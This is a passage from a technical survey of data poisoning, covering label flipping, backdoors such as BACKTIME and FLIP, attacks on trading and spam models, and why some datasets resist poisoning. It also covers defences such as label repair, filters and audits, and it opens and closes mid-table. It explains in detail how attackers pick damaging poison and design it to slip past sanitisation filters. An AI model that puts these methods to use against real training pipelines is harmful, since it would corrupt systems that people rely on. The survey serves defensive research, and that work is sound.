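| Clean model | 500 / 450 | 30 / 20 | 53% | $1,300 |
| 20 more mistakes on ordinary days | 480 / 470 | 30 / 20 | 51% | $900 |
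| 20 more mistakes on large moves | 500 / 450 | 10 / 40 | 51% | −$1,900 |

Both damaged models are two points less accurate than the clean model, a drop that could easily be chance. But one still makes most of the original profit, while the other loses more than the clean model earned, a difference that someone who looked only at accuracy would miss.

Of the $1,300 that the clean model earns, $800 comes from the 50 large moves. Trading costs of only 0.13% per trade would eliminate the entire profit. Real costs are of a similar size. Chen and colleagues assumed 0.1% for the largest companies and 0.2% for others, which cut their weekly strategy's annual return from 85% to 55%. A slight loss of accuracy might therefore make a strategy unprofitable even if the attacker could not target the large moves.

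The attacker's job is harder than the example suggests. The attacker changes labels in the training data, but the 20 costly mistakes have to occur on future days. Flipping the labels of past windows that came before large moves will work only if similar windows come before large moves again and the model has learned to recognise them. PGA and the 2021 attack also weight every training example equally, so they don't favour the labels with the most money at stake. They might lower accuracy more than the attack on Google shares did but cost the trader less.

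Profit is the right measure for someone who relies on a trading model, but it is noisy because a few trades can decide the result. Researchers often report the Sharpe ratio, which divides the average return (usually the part above a risk-free rate) by how much returns vary. An attack that made returns vary more could lower this ratio without lowering the average return. Chen and colleagues judge their forecasts mainly by portfolio returns and Sharpe ratios.

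### Overlapping windows and changing markets

Most experiments on label flipping treat the training examples as separate, but consecutive price windows are nearly identical. With the settings used for Google, each window shares 29 of its 30 prices with the next, and 13 of the 14 daily changes that determine its label also help determine the next label.

Runs of flips in consecutive windows therefore probably do more harm than scattered flips, as with flips in tight groups of network flows. An attack that selects the least profitable windows probably produces many such runs, because a sharp fall on one day is within the horizon of 14 consecutive windows. The Google experiment's roughly 200 flips may have involved as few as 15 large price moves.

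A baseline of random flips would mostly change isolated labels, so a designed attack could beat it just by flipping labels in runs, without finding especially damaging windows. A fairer baseline would flip randomly chosen runs of the same lengths as the attack's.

Overlapping windows also make a test set less informative than its size suggests. Three or four years of daily prices contain hundreds of windows but only about 50 to 70 separate 14-day periods. With 60 independent outcomes, the standard error of a measured accuracy near 50% is about 6 percentage points, so an accuracy of 53% would be indistinguishable from guessing. Gallagher and colleagues avoided a common mistake by dividing their data by date. A random division would have put near-copies of the training windows in the test set, as happens with network traffic.

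The order of the data also matters because markets change. A pattern that preceded rising prices in 2008 may not predict them in 2016. A model can therefore lose money without any attack, so researchers have to compare clean and poisoned models over the same period, and preferably over several. If the owner regularly retrains on only the latest few years, poisoned labels eventually drop out of the training data. The 2021 attack doesn't cover this case because it is limited to offline training.

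Some price patterns last much longer, though. Chen and colleagues trained the network that measures how similar charts are on data from 1993 to 1999, chose between versions using data from 2000, and then left it unchanged. Forecasts based on it were still profitable in tests covering 2001 to 2025. Contamination in the 1990s data could have affected the forecasts throughout that period.

### Forecasts without classes

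Many financial models predict a number, such as next week's price, rather than a class such as "buy" or "sell". Their training data has no class labels to flip, so the attacker has to decide which values to change and by how much.

Alfeld, Zhu and Barford (2016), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Autoregressive Models*, offer a different framework for this case. An autoregressive model predicts the next value in a series as a weighted sum of the latest ones:

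> xₜ = θ₁xₜ₋₁ + θ₂xₜ₋₂ + … + θ_d xₜ₋d

To forecast further ahead, the forecaster feeds each prediction back into the formula. In the paper's example, the weights are 0.5 and −0.6, Monday's value is 1 and Tuesday's is 2. The forecast for Wednesday is 0.5 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.4. Thursday's is 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.6 × 2 = −1, and Friday's is −0.74.

If an attacker reports 2.5 for Tuesday instead of 2, all three forecasts change:

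| | Wednesday | Thursday | Friday |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 0.40 | −1.00 | −0.74 |
| Tuesday raised to 2.5 | 0.65 | −1.18 | −0.98 |

The attacker has a target series t in mind and chooses the changes δ that bring the forecasts closest to it:

> Minimise ‖forecast(x + δ) − t‖², with the size of δ at most β

Here the budget β limits the size of the changes, whereas the budget for label flipping limits their number. The model is linear, so doubling a change doubles its effect on every forecast. The problem therefore has a form that standard software can solve exactly, at least for common kinds of budget, whereas the label-flipping problem does not.

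The researchers tested the attack on American natural-gas prices from 2014. The model used five past values to forecast the next ten days. One attacker wanted upward spikes of 0.15 on the fifth and tenth days, and another wanted dips of the same size. Both could only raise past values, by a total of 0.1. The first attacker came close to achieving both spikes, while the second was much more successful with the later dip than the earlier one. The survey by Zeng and colleagues describes the 0.1 limit as 10%, but it is an amount on the price scale.

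In simulations with 1,000 different models, the optimal attack clearly beat the simpler methods of changing values one at a time and taking the best of 100 random attempts. But on the gas prices, changing values one at a time did almost as well. The benefit of optimising therefore depends on the model and the attacker's limits, as it does for label flips.

This attack changes the recent values that a fixed model uses to make a forecast. Despite the paper's title, it doesn't interfere with training. In their 2019 paper, Alfeld and colleagues move the attack to training time. The forecaster cuts the series into overlapping windows before training, so a single altered value appears in several examples, as the target in one and as a feature in others. Similarly, in the eight-day series above, lowering the price on day 5 from 104 to 100 flips the first label to "sell" and changes the features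 of the last two examples.

The stock prediction experiments used artificial series of 100 values and no market data. The attacker wanted the victim to learn a particular set of target weights, and the attacker's loss measured how far the learned weights were from them. For the nearest targets, increasing the attacker's budget eightfold reduced the average loss only from 0.39 to 0.29.

Backdoors also exist for models that predict numbers. In *BACKTIME* (2024), the attacker inserts a trigger pattern at chosen points in the training series and overwrites the values that follow with a pattern they choose. Overwriting these values has the same purpose as changing a label, but the new values also become inputs for later examples. *Beyond Immediate Activation* (2026) studies a related attack and mentions financial analysis as one use of such models. It assumes the attacker has full access to the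 training data but no knowledge of the victim model.

### Misleading a trained trading model

Much of the recent research on attacking trading systems concerns evasion, in which the attacker alters the prices or news a model receives after training, rather than label contamination. In *Targeted Manipulation*, Luszczynski (2025) doubled the slope of a stock forecast by altering the input prices, with full access to the model. In *SAMLAF*, Apruzzese and Rizvani (2026) describe a weaker attacker who slightly changes one share's price on one day. The forecasts hardly changed, but the trading system's final return was lower in over 60% of the tests because one different trade affected all the later ones. Rizvani and colleagues altered headlines on one day of a 14-month simulation, either by swapping letters for lookalikes or by adding text that people couldn't see. The two methods reduced a return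 of 19.2% by 3.7 and 3.2 percentage points on average, and by 17.7 points in the worst case, though some alterations increased it. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, Wang and Saxena (2026) found that three language models each sold an entire shareholding after one fake headline. The models also sold after reading the false press release that cost Emulex $2.2 billion in market value within 16 minutes in 2000. These results are further evidence that small errors can be expensive and that researchers should measure the damage in money. But none of these attacks changed a training label, so they can't show whether PGA or the 2021 attack would work on a stock predictor.

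## Why the same attack succeeds on some data and fails on others

The results from spam, network traffic, images and share prices are hard to compare, because almost every experiment used a different attack, victim model and budget. In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem for linear classifiers by keeping all three the same and changing only the data. The damage varied more than tenfold between datasets. Their attacks insert new examples instead of changing labels, so only part of their explanation applies to label poisoning.

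### The same attacks on seven datasets

The attacker in these tests knows the training data, the test data and the learning method, and may add poison examples equal to 3% of the clean training set. A poison example can have either label and any features within a permitted range, such as pixel values between 0 and 1. Suya and colleagues tried four published attacks. Three first flip labels to produce a bad classifier, then search for a few poison examples that will make the victim's training produce a similar one.

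The table shows the most damage any of the four attacks did to a linear SVM. The datasets are three pairs of handwritten digits from MNIST, photographs of dogs and fish (Dogfish), census records (Adult), and Enron emails. Filtered Enron leaves out the 3% of emails closest to the clean classifier's boundary. The last two columns are explained below.

| Dataset | Clean error (%) | Added error (points) | Damage ratio | Separability | Separation ÷ size |
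|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1–7 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| MNIST 6–9 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 0.9 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult | 21.5 | 3.2 | 1.1 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST 4–9 | 4.3 | 6.6 | 2.3 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8 | 7.9 | 2.7 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron | 2.9 | 31.9 | 11.0 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Filtered Enron | 0.2 | 33.1 | 11.4 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

The pattern for logistic regression was almost the same. Clean error predicts vulnerability poorly. The attack did the most damage on Filtered Enron, which had the lowest clean error, and little on Adult, which had the highest.

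By test error alone, the Dogfish figure would be much higher, and Dogfish would be about as vulnerable as Enron. Error rose from 0.8% to 31.8% on the test photographs, but only from 0.1% to 6.5% on the clean training photographs. Suya and colleagues think the attack had overfitted to a small test set that the attacker could see, so they took both sets into account.

The four attacks mostly did similar damage on any one dataset, so the choice of dataset mattered more than the choice of attack. This may be partly because three of the attacks aim for the same kind of target classifier. The attacks were also not the best possible. Several did less damage to Enron with larger budgets, which an optimal attack would not do under mild conditions. The datasets that look robust may therefore be robust only to the attacks known in 2023.

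### Separation, spread and permitted poison

Suya and colleagues explain the differences with three quantities, all measured along the direction of w, the clean classifier's list of weights. The classifier scores an example x by its position in that direction, w · x.

> Separation = |average of w · x in class +1 − average of w · x in class −1|
>
> Spread = √(p₊ · variance of w · x in class +1 + p₋ · variance of w · x in class −1)
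>
> Size = largest w · x − smallest w · x, among all permitted poison examples

Here p₊ and p₋ are the shares of the two classes. Separability is the separation divided by the spread. When separability is high, few clean examples lie near the boundary, so a small shift in the boundary causes few mistakes. The size limits how extreme a poison example can be. Extreme examples with wrong labels produce large losses, and training adjusts the model to reduce those losses.

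For an SVM, these quantities lead to an upper limit on the damage from any insertion attack. Let L be the clean classifier's average loss on clean data, and ε the poison as a share of the clean data:

> Error after poisoning ≤ L + ε · (1 + Size)

L tends to be small when the classes are well separated, and the other term is small when the permitted range is narrow. But the limit is loose. Even a tightened version put the worst possible error at about 20% for MNIST 1–7 and 35% for Dogfish, while the best attacks reached 3.6% and 8.7%, so the theory doesn't prove that MNIST 1–7 is safe at this budget.

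### One feature, two bell curves

The theory is exact in a simplified case with a single feature. Suppose the two classes are equally common, each follows a Gaussian bell curve with spread σ, and their centres are a distance d apart, at −d/2 and d/2. The best boundary is at zero, and its clean error is Φ(−d/(2σ)), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

The attacker may add examples anywhere between −u and u. The victim's weight can only be +1 or −1, so it chooses only where to put the boundary and which side to call +1. Suya and colleagues proved that the attacker needs only two kinds of poison example, those at −u labelled +1 and those at u labelled −1. Depending on the numbers, the poison either moves the boundary or reverses the classifier.

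An SVM's loss is zero for an example that is at least 1 unit beyond the boundary on the correct side, and otherwise grows steadily with distance. Every example with a loss therefore pulls on the boundary equally hard, however far away it is. If all the poison pulls the same way, the boundary moves a distance s, until the clean examples it has reached pull back just as hard:

> ½Φ((s − d/2 + 1)/σ) − ½Φ((−s − d/2 + 1)/σ) = ε

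The error is then:

> ½Φ((s − d/2)/σ) + ½Φ((−s − d/2)/σ)

The table gives the solution for d = 10 and ε = 3%.

| Spread (σ) | Separability (d/σ) | Boundary shift (s) | Clean error | Error after poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2.45 | 0.00% | 0.27% |
| 2 | 5 | 0.99 | 0.62% | 1.20% |
| 5 | 2 | 0.52 | 15.87% | 16.00% |

The final error rises as separability falls, as the theory predicts, but the added error is largest in the middle row, at about 0.6 percentage points. When the classes overlap heavily, moving the boundary creates mistakes in one class and corrects nearly as many in the other.

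All three increases are far below 3 points. If the boundary can reach only one class, the share of clean examples it moves past can't exceed the share of poisoned examples, because those clean examples would pull the boundary back. The damage ratio therefore stays below 1.

Reversal does far more harm. Suppose that the attacker divides the poison equally between the two extremes. Each poison example then costs the correct classifier a loss of 1 + u and costs the reversed classifier nothing. On clean data, the reversed classifier's average loss is higher by about d/2 + 1 if the classes barely overlap. Training therefore prefers the reversed classifier when:

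> ε · (1 + u) ≥ d/2 + 1

With d = 10 and ε = 3%, the attacker needs to place poison about 199 units from the centre, 40 times as far out as the middle of either class. The error in the middle row would then rise from 0.62% to 99.38%.

When u and d are both large, the condition is roughly that d/2u, the separation divided by the size, is less than ε. In the table of real datasets, only the two versions of Enron have a ratio below 0.03. The match is suggestive at best, because real classifiers have many weights, which can be any size, and the SVM's error on Enron ended at about 35%, well short of a full reversal.

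The sudden jump also depends on the fixed weight. In simulations where the weight could take any value, the error rose gradually as u increased. Training on extreme poison produced a smaller weight, which lowered the loss on the poison but also brought the scores of the clean classes closer together. A slight shift of the boundary could then misclassify many more examples.

### Changing one factor at a time

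The seven datasets differ in too many ways to show which factor causes the damage, and Suya and colleagues claim only a correlation. They also ran preliminary experiments in which they altered the MNIST 1–7 dataset.

One experiment allowed poison pixels to exceed the normal maximum of 1, which would be impossible in a real image, while keeping the clean data and its separability the same. Added error rose from 2.4 points at the normal maximum to 3.6 at a maximum of 2, 7.8 at 5, and 15.6 at 10. This is good evidence that the permitted range of pixel values matters independently of separability.

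One experiment reduced separability by replacing the digits furthest from the boundary with copies of those closest to it. The error added by the attack rose gradually from 2.4 to 8.1 points as separability fell from 6.25 to 4.55, even though clean error hardly changed. The separation relative to size also fell by about half, so this experiment can't isolate the effect of separability.

### Why Adult resists

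The Adult dataset seems to contradict the theory, because poisoning added only 3.2 percentage points of error even though the classes must overlap. An SVM misclassifies 21.5% of the clean records, and the classes' separability is only 1.45 when measured on all the test data.

The 9.65 in the table excludes records that the clean classifier already gets wrong, because poisoning can't turn those into new mistakes. The records that the classifier gets right are mostly far from the boundary, so a small shift in the boundary affects few of them. Suya and colleagues found that separability correlates with the final error when measured on all the data, and with the error added by poisoning when measured only on the correctly classified data. For the other datasets, the two measurements give similar results.

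Another possible reason, suggested by the one-feature example, is that moving the boundary also corrects some existing mistakes when the classes overlap. But the explanation for Adult is weaker than for the other datasets. Leaving out misclassified records, which lie on the wrong side of the boundary, automatically makes the classes look further apart. The result also depends on the model. For logistic regression, Adult's separability on the correctly classified records is 4.62, lower than Dogfish's, although Adult lost much less accuracy.

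"Robust" is also relative here. The attack added 3.2 points of error, slightly more than the amount of poison, so it meets the researchers' own test for an effective attack. An error of almost 25% may also be unacceptable to someone relying on the classifier, however little of it the attacker caused.

### When the features are fixed

An attacker who can change only labels can't create extreme examples. The only possible poison is the existing data with the opposite labels.

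This matters most for Enron. Suya and colleagues let each feature take any value between its lowest and highest in the dataset. If the features are word counts, one poison email could contain every word at its highest count, much like the dictionary attack on SpamBayes. The training set has no such email to relabel, so the 32-point increase is a poor guide to what label flips would do to a spam filter. At a 10% budget, the 2021 attack had a damage ratio of 1.25 on Spambase, about a ninth of the ratio for inserted poison on Enron.

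In the one-feature example, flipping the label of an example far from the boundary makes it pull on the boundary as hard as an inserted example would. It exerted no pull before the flip, so nothing else changes. The boundary shifts in the table would therefore be the same if the attacker flipped 3% of the labels, choosing the examples of one class furthest from the boundary. This helps to explain why flips far from the boundary did more harm than flips close to it in the early experiments. Flipping an example near the boundary may also remove a pull in the other direction, but the shifted boundary would soon classify that example by its new label.

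Reversal becomes much harder. When the spread is 1, the attacker would have to flip about 43% of the labels, even if they chose the examples furthest from the boundary. Inserting poison 199 units out would also achieve reversal, with a budget of 3%.

Damage should vary less between datasets without the size factor, and it apparently does. At the 10% budget, the 2021 attack's ratios for logistic regression ranged from 0.73 to 1.25, while the ratios for inserted poison ranged from 0.8 to more than 11. But the two sets of results used different datasets and budgets, and some of the 2021 errors probably came from training data.

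The ratios above 1 also show a limit of the one-feature example. A classifier with many weights can tilt its boundary as well as slide it, and clustered label flips can make it tilt. PGA is designed to cause this tilt by aligning the weights with those of a reversed classifier.

ALFA and FALFA can produce very different results even though they flip labels on the same datasets with the same budget, so the finding that all attacks do similar damage does not apply here.

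### Hard tasks

Chang and colleagues, who developed FALFA, offer another explanation, which is that poisoning has little effect on a task that is already difficult. The table lists the clean accuracies alongside their results for a 10% budget. The last column shows results for PoisSVM, an older attack that inserts examples.

| Dataset | Clean test accuracy (%) | Lost to random flips (points) | Lost to ALFA | Lost to FALFA | Lost to PoisSVM |
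|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banknote | 100.0 | 1.4 | 10.9 | 10.3 | 1.1 |
| Texture | 99.8 | 0.5 | 7.9 | 4.9 | 1.2 |
| Ringnorm | 97.8 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 6.4 | 1.7 |
| Breastcancer | 95.0 | 2.5 | 7.2 | 9.1 | 5.3 |
| HTRU2 | 92.6 | 0.7 | 9.2 | 9.4 | 0.7 |
| Phoneme | 85.6 | 3.5 | 6.8 | 11.6 | 0.9 |
| Australian | 81.9 | 0.7 | 4.9 | 8.3 | 4.5 |
| CMC | 77.5 | −0.2 | 3.5 | 5.7 | 15.1 |
| Abalone | 76.5 | 0.8 | 9.5 | 7.7 | 1.8 |
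| Yeast | 65.8 | −0.2 | 10.4 | 2.3 | 1.9 |

Yeast was the only dataset that Chang and colleagues classed as hard. Increasing FALFA's budget had a limited effect on test accuracy there but raised accuracy on the contaminated training labels. The researchers suggest that once a model is close to guessing, an attack can't raise the test loss further, so it lowers the training loss instead. The model then overfits the wrong labels. A model owner who looked only at training accuracy might think the task had become easier.

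FALFA's small effect on Yeast can't be explained by the classifier having too little accuracy to lose, though that explanation is reasonable for a model close to guessing. The Yeast classifier had 65.8% accuracy and its two classes are nearly equal in size, so it could still lose about 16 points. ALFA lowered its accuracy by 10.4 points, so FALFA probably missed damaging flips that ALFA found. The five FALFA runs on Yeast also varied so much that a loss of 2.3 points can't be distinguished from no loss.

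The comparison may not be entirely fair, because ALFA chose its flips to attack an SVM with an RBF kernel and FALFA chose its flips to attack a neural network, and the paper doesn't state clearly which victim models the table covers. Even so, the other nine datasets don't support the idea that difficulty protects a model. FALFA lowered performance by an average of 8.0 points on the five easy datasets and 8.3 points on the four of medium difficulty.

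Well-separated classes gave no obvious protection either. A neural network classified every test banknote correctly before the attack but lost about 10 percentage points of accuracy afterwards. The theory for linear classifiers probably fails here because a flexible model can fit a small region where most labels are wrong without moving its whole boundary, however far apart the classes are.

Which attack does the most damage also depends on the data. In the version of CMC, a survey of contraceptive use, that Chang and colleagues used, 77% of the labels belong to one class, so the model's clean accuracy of 77.5% is hardly better than always predicting that class. Inserted examples lowered its accuracy by 15.1 points, while the stronger label-flipping attack lowered it by 5.7. On the other nine datasets, both label-flipping attacks did more damage than the inserted examples.

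### Features the attacker can't see or change

The attacks discussed so far assume that the attacker knows every feature. Two attacks that change features as well as labels were tested on several applications, and one of them shows what happens when the attacker doesn't know every feature.

In their 2017 study of transfer between models, Muñoz-González and colleagues applied the same method, back-gradient optimisation, to spam, malware and handwritten digits. It trains the victim model for a limited number of steps, then retraces them to estimate how each feature of a poison example affected the final error, without storing the full training history. The attacker adjusts the features accordingly and repeats the process.

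The damage differed between applications. The small neural network resisted the attack better than two linear models on Spambase, but seemed as vulnerable as they were on ransomware. Logistic regression trained to classify the ten digits made almost twice as many mistakes when poison made up less than 6% of the training set. When the attacker wanted only 8s to be mistaken for 3s, less than 4% poison raised the error on 8s from about 20% to 50%.

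In a smaller test with three kinds of digit, the attacker added 10 examples to 1,000. The error of logistic regression rose from 2% to 4.3%, compared with 2.1% for random label flips, while a deep network's error hardly changed. The same number of added examples can therefore affect linear and deep models differently on the same data. In all these experiments, the attacker knew the features and the training examples.

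In *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018) dropped those assumptions one at a time. FAIL stands for the four things they varied: the features the attacker knows, the learning algorithm, the training examples the attacker has (instances), and the features the attacker can change (leverage).

StingRay is a targeted attack. It starts with training examples that resemble the target but already have the label the attacker wants the target to receive. It copies some of the target's features into these examples, discards any examples that would noticeably harm the model's other predictions, and adds the rest to the training set. Someone else then labels them, so the attacker controls the features but not the labels, which is the opposite of label contamination.

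Suciu and colleagues tried StingRay on four applications, here with full knowledge of the victim:

| Application | Victim model | What the attacker can change | Success rate | Average number of poison examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects in photographs | Deep network | Pixels, by small amounts | 70% | 16 |
| Detecting Android malware | Linear SVM | Features of apps | 50% | 77 |
| Predicting data breaches | Random forest | Some records of malicious activity | 34% | 18 |
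| Predicting which software flaws criminals will exploit | Linear SVM | Features taken from Twitter | 6% | 7 |

The predictor of exploited flaws also uses public databases that the attacker can't edit, and Suciu and colleagues attribute the low success rate to these fixed features. The 34% success rate for data breaches combines a 5% rate for an attacker who could influence only a few of the features with a 63% rate for one who had more influence.

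Hidden features were an even bigger obstacle for the attack on malware detection. The detector uses 545,333 features. An attacker who knew 60% of them succeeded 12% of the time, and one who knew 20% succeeded 3% of the time. In both cases, more than three quarters of the attacks had appeared to work on the attacker's own surrogate model. An attacker who knew all the features but could change only about 40% of them succeeded 32% of the time.

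These limits made little difference for photographs. Hiding the outer part of each image left the success rate at 63% or 71%, depending on how much was hidden, and stopping the attacker from changing some pixels left it between 70% and 78%. Suciu and colleagues suggest that the edges of a photograph contain little specific to it, and that smaller changes made the poison less conspicuous. A malware detector may rely on a few rare features that no others can replace.

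An attacker who only changes labels doesn't need to modify features, but features the attacker can't see still matter. PGA and the 2021 attack both train a surrogate on the victim's features to decide which labels to flip. If many features are missing, the surrogate could rank the flips badly, just as a surrogate with missing features gave a wrong estimate of StingRay's chances on malware. Compared with photo classifiers, this is probably a bigger problem for spam filters and intrusion detectors, which can use sender reputation or internal network records that outsiders never see. Neither PGA nor the 2021 attack was tested with features missing.

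### How much data a task needs

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, propose a more general explanation. Suppose that the most efficient learning method needs n clean examples to predict the answer for a particular input reliably. Their conjecture is that if the training set has N examples, an attacker can make any method do no better than guessing on that input by inserting or removing about N/n examples:

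> Largest number of poisoned examples that any method can tolerate ≤ Θ(N/n)

The symbol Θ means "up to a constant factor". If a task needs 1,000 examples and the training set has 100,000, no method could tolerate more than about 100 poisoned examples, multiplied by some unknown constant. Tasks that need more data would be easier to poison. Intuitively, once the poison reaches this level, a random sample just large enough to learn from will probably contain at least one poisoned example.

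Wang and colleagues proved the rule for some simple tasks. In one, the features already sort the examples perfectly into k groups, and the method only has to learn each group's label, which takes a number of examples proportional to k. The attacker can swap the correct label with another chosen at random throughout the training set, which changes about 2N/k examples. The method then can't tell which of the k labels is right. In a much harder task, the inputs have nothing in common, so the method must memorise the answer for each of m inputs. This takes a number of examples proportional to m, while the attacker has to change only the roughly N/m copies of one input.

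Both proofs need only label changes, so they are more relevant to label contamination than the theory of separability, which relies partly on inserting extreme examples.

More generally, suppose the data could come from either of two distributions with different correct answers. Let δ be the total variation distance between them, which is the largest difference in the probability they assign to any event. A learning method needs at least about 1/δ examples to tell the distributions apart. An attacker can make one look exactly like the other by changing about δN of N training examples. If the examples that distinguish them are rare, δ is small, so the method needs a lot of data and the attacker needs to change only a small fraction of it.

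This fits several earlier results. SpamBayes scored a rare word from the few messages that contained it, so a small number of attack emails could reverse the score. In Zaro's version of CICIDS2017, only about one flow in 16,000 is a web attack, and an attacker could remove every web attack label by relabeling about 100 flows.

The conjecture fits share prices less well, because a stock predictor may need a lot of data simply because its labels are noisy. Suppose a pattern precedes a rise 53% of the time. A method that follows the majority needs about 750 examples to have a 95% chance of predicting "rise". The conjecture would then put the lethal dose at about 0.13% of the labels (1 in 750), times a constant. But in a large training set, the attacker would have to flip about 3% of the labels to remove the majority. The constant would have to be more than 20, and to grow as the signal became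 weaker. Tasks that need a lot of data because their labels are noisy may therefore be harder to poison than the conjecture suggests.

The conjecture also concerns one prediction at a time. Suya and colleagues argue that it may overstate the threat from availability attacks, because these must damage many predictions with one set of poison examples, and the poison that ruins one prediction may not affect another. They add that n is usually unknown, and they see separability as a first step towards identifying what determines it. The permitted range of poison also affects the damage, independently of n. Allowing brighter poison pixels raised the damage to MNIST 1–7 more than sixfold without changing the clean data, so n must have stayed the same.

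### Deep networks and learned features

Separability can also depend on the features that a network extracts. Suya and colleagues used deep networks to turn photographs of trucks and ships into features, then attacked a linear classifier trained on those features. The longer the deep network had trained, the more separable the two classes became and the less damage the attack did. The correlation between separability and damage was −0.98. It weakened to −0.66 when the deep network's training data included no trucks or ships.

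The same relationship could help explain why a linear classifier on DINOv2 features lost so little accuracy when 40% of its labels were human mistakes. We would also expect a small loss if the conjecture is true, because good features reduce the number of examples a classifier needs. Neither explanation has to hold for label flips designed against such a classifier, since an attacker could still choose any example to relabel.

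Measures of class separability become unreliable when the networks differ. With similar small networks, poison equal to 3% of the data added 1.1 percentage points of error on MNIST and 4.3 on CIFAR-10, where the classes were much less separable. A stronger attack added 9.6 points for the small MNIST network and 13.7 for a larger network on CIFAR-10. But the larger network had made the CIFAR-10 classes more separable than the MNIST ones, so the theory predicted more damage on MNIST. Separability is therefore more useful for comparing datasets under one kind of model than for deciding whether a language-model spam filter is safer than a deep image classifier.

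## Whether defences carry over between domains

A defence works on new data only if its assumptions still hold. For example, a defence may assume that similar inputs have the same label. This is usually true of photographs, but similar price charts are often followed by opposite price movements. Researchers have tested the general defences described below on images, emails, film reviews and citation networks, but not on network traffic or share prices. For those two domains, we can only judge whether the assumptions are plausible.

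### Repairing labels from their neighbours

Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018) proposed one of the simplest defences in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*. They expected the most harmful flips to lie far from the decision boundary, where nearly all the surrounding examples have the opposite label. For each training example, their method finds the k examples with the most similar features. If the share of these neighbours with the most common label reaches a threshold, the method gives the example that label. The owner can repeat the process until no more labels change.

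In this invented case, the only feature is the number of suspicious words in an email, and k is 3. The attacker has relabelled email A as spam.

| Email | Suspicious words | True label | Label before repair | Three nearest labels | Label after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | Legitimate | Spam | 3 legitimate | Legitimate |
| B | 2 | Legitimate | Legitimate | 2 legitimate, 1 spam | Legitimate |
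| C | 4 | Legitimate | Legitimate | 2 legitimate, 1 spam | Legitimate |
| D | 5 | Legitimate | Legitimate | 2 legitimate, 1 spam | Legitimate |
| E | 10 | Spam | Spam | 2 spam, 1 legitimate | Spam |
| F | 11 | Legitimate | Legitimate | 3 spam | Spam |
| G | 13 | Spam | Spam | 2 spam, 1 legitimate | Spam |
| H | 14 | Spam | Spam | 2 spam, 1 legitimate | Spam |

The repair corrects A's label but mislabels F, a legitimate email with many suspicious words, such as a bank's warning about fraud. Each email's label differs from those of all three of its neighbours, so no threshold would correct A without also changing F. Where classes overlap, many correctly labelled examples have neighbours with a different label, as F does.

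Paudice and colleagues argue that the repair is likely to mislabel a similar share of each class and so barely harm the classifier. Similar shares are less likely when one class is rare. If harmless flows far outnumber attacks in some region of the feature space, most attacks there have mostly harmless neighbours, and the repair would relabel them as harmless, which would help an intruder.

The method also fails when the flipped labels are clustered. If the attacker relabelled A, B and C, all three would keep their wrong labels, and the repair would change D to spam as well. The researchers left coordinated label flips to future work.

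The repair was tested on measurements of breast tumours, handwritten 1s and 7s, and the Spambase email dataset, using a linear classifier and 100 training examples for each. Flipping 20% of the labels multiplied the error by 2.8 for tumours, 6.0 for digits and 4.5 for Spambase. After the repair, the error was close to its original level for tumours and Spambase, and slightly above it for digits. Without an attack, the repair made the classifier slightly worse.

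These results suggest that the method works on more than one kind of data, including spam. But the defender had 100 trusted examples for choosing k, as many as the whole training set, and could have trained on those instead. The method is more useful when the trusted set is much smaller than the training set, but the experiments didn't include that case.

Share prices are an extreme case of overlap. If similar price patterns preceded a rise 53% of the time, an example's label would disagree with the majority of its 11 nearest neighbours almost half the time. The repair could therefore change nearly half the labels even if all of them were correct.

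### Filters and attackers who plan for them

An owner can also delete suspicious examples before training. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang tested five filters that do this, each deleting 5% of each class. Two deleted the examples farthest from their class average, one measuring distance in all directions and the other only along the line between the two class averages. The other three deleted, respectively, examples far from their nearest neighbours, examples that a model trained on all the data fitted badly, and examples outside the data's main patterns of variation.

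Older attacks, designed without defenders' filters in mind, failed against them. New attacks that took the filters into account added poison equal to 3% of the training data. They raised the error of a linear SVM from 3% to 24% on Enron emails and from 12% to 29% on film reviews, whichever filter the defender used. One of these attacks raised the error on photographs of dogs and fish from about 1% to 8%, but had hardly any effect on handwritten 1s and 7s.

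The filters failed partly because they learned what normal data look like from a set that was already poisoned. Several similar strange examples make each other look ordinary, whereas a single one stands out. Class averages are harder to shift by poisoning 3% of the data, but an attacker who can estimate a filter's limits can keep the poisoned examples within them.

The same filters were therefore nearly sufficient for digits but badly inadequate for spam. Suya and colleagues, who used no filters, also found Enron far more vulnerable than the digits. A defender who had tested the filters only on digits would have been much too confident about email.

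An attacker who can change only labels has fewer ways to avoid a filter, and the label-flip attack that Koh and colleagues tried was weaker than their other attacks. But an attacker limited to labels can still flip those of examples that lie close together, like emails A, B and C. And a filter that deletes 5% of the data can't remove all the wrong labels if the attacker has changed 10%.

Researchers should test a defence against attacks designed to defeat it, and on data whose classes overlap. If they try only older attacks, the defence may seem effective only because those attacks were poorly prepared.

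### Auditing labels with independent features

Dey and Islam followed much of this advice in their October 2026 study of label audits, which are checks for suspicious labels before training. They used FLIP, the label-only backdoor, to change 3% of the labels in CIFAR-10. In one version, the network learned to classify dogs as cats when the photograph contained the trigger.

They first checked whether each image's label agreed with its neighbours' labels, as in the repair method, and varied only the features used to find the neighbours. They measured how often the check ranked a randomly chosen flipped label as more suspicious than a randomly chosen unflipped one, which would be 50% by chance. For the dog-to-cat attack, the figure was 55% with features from a network trained on the contaminated labels and 97% with features from DINOv2, which had never used those labels. The same type of network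 trained on clean labels gave 99.5%, so the 55% result was poor because the network had learned to fit the wrong labels.

Their best audit compared each image with the average features of every class and deleted images that matched another class better than their own. The next table compares this audit with SPECTRE, an established defence that uses the contaminated network's features to search for unusual images within each class. The researchers retrained the network after each deletion.

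| Attack and defence | Images deleted, of 50,000 | Accuracy (%) | Backdoor success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer, none | 0 | 89.5 | 99.7 |
| Truck to deer, SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9 | 1.0 |
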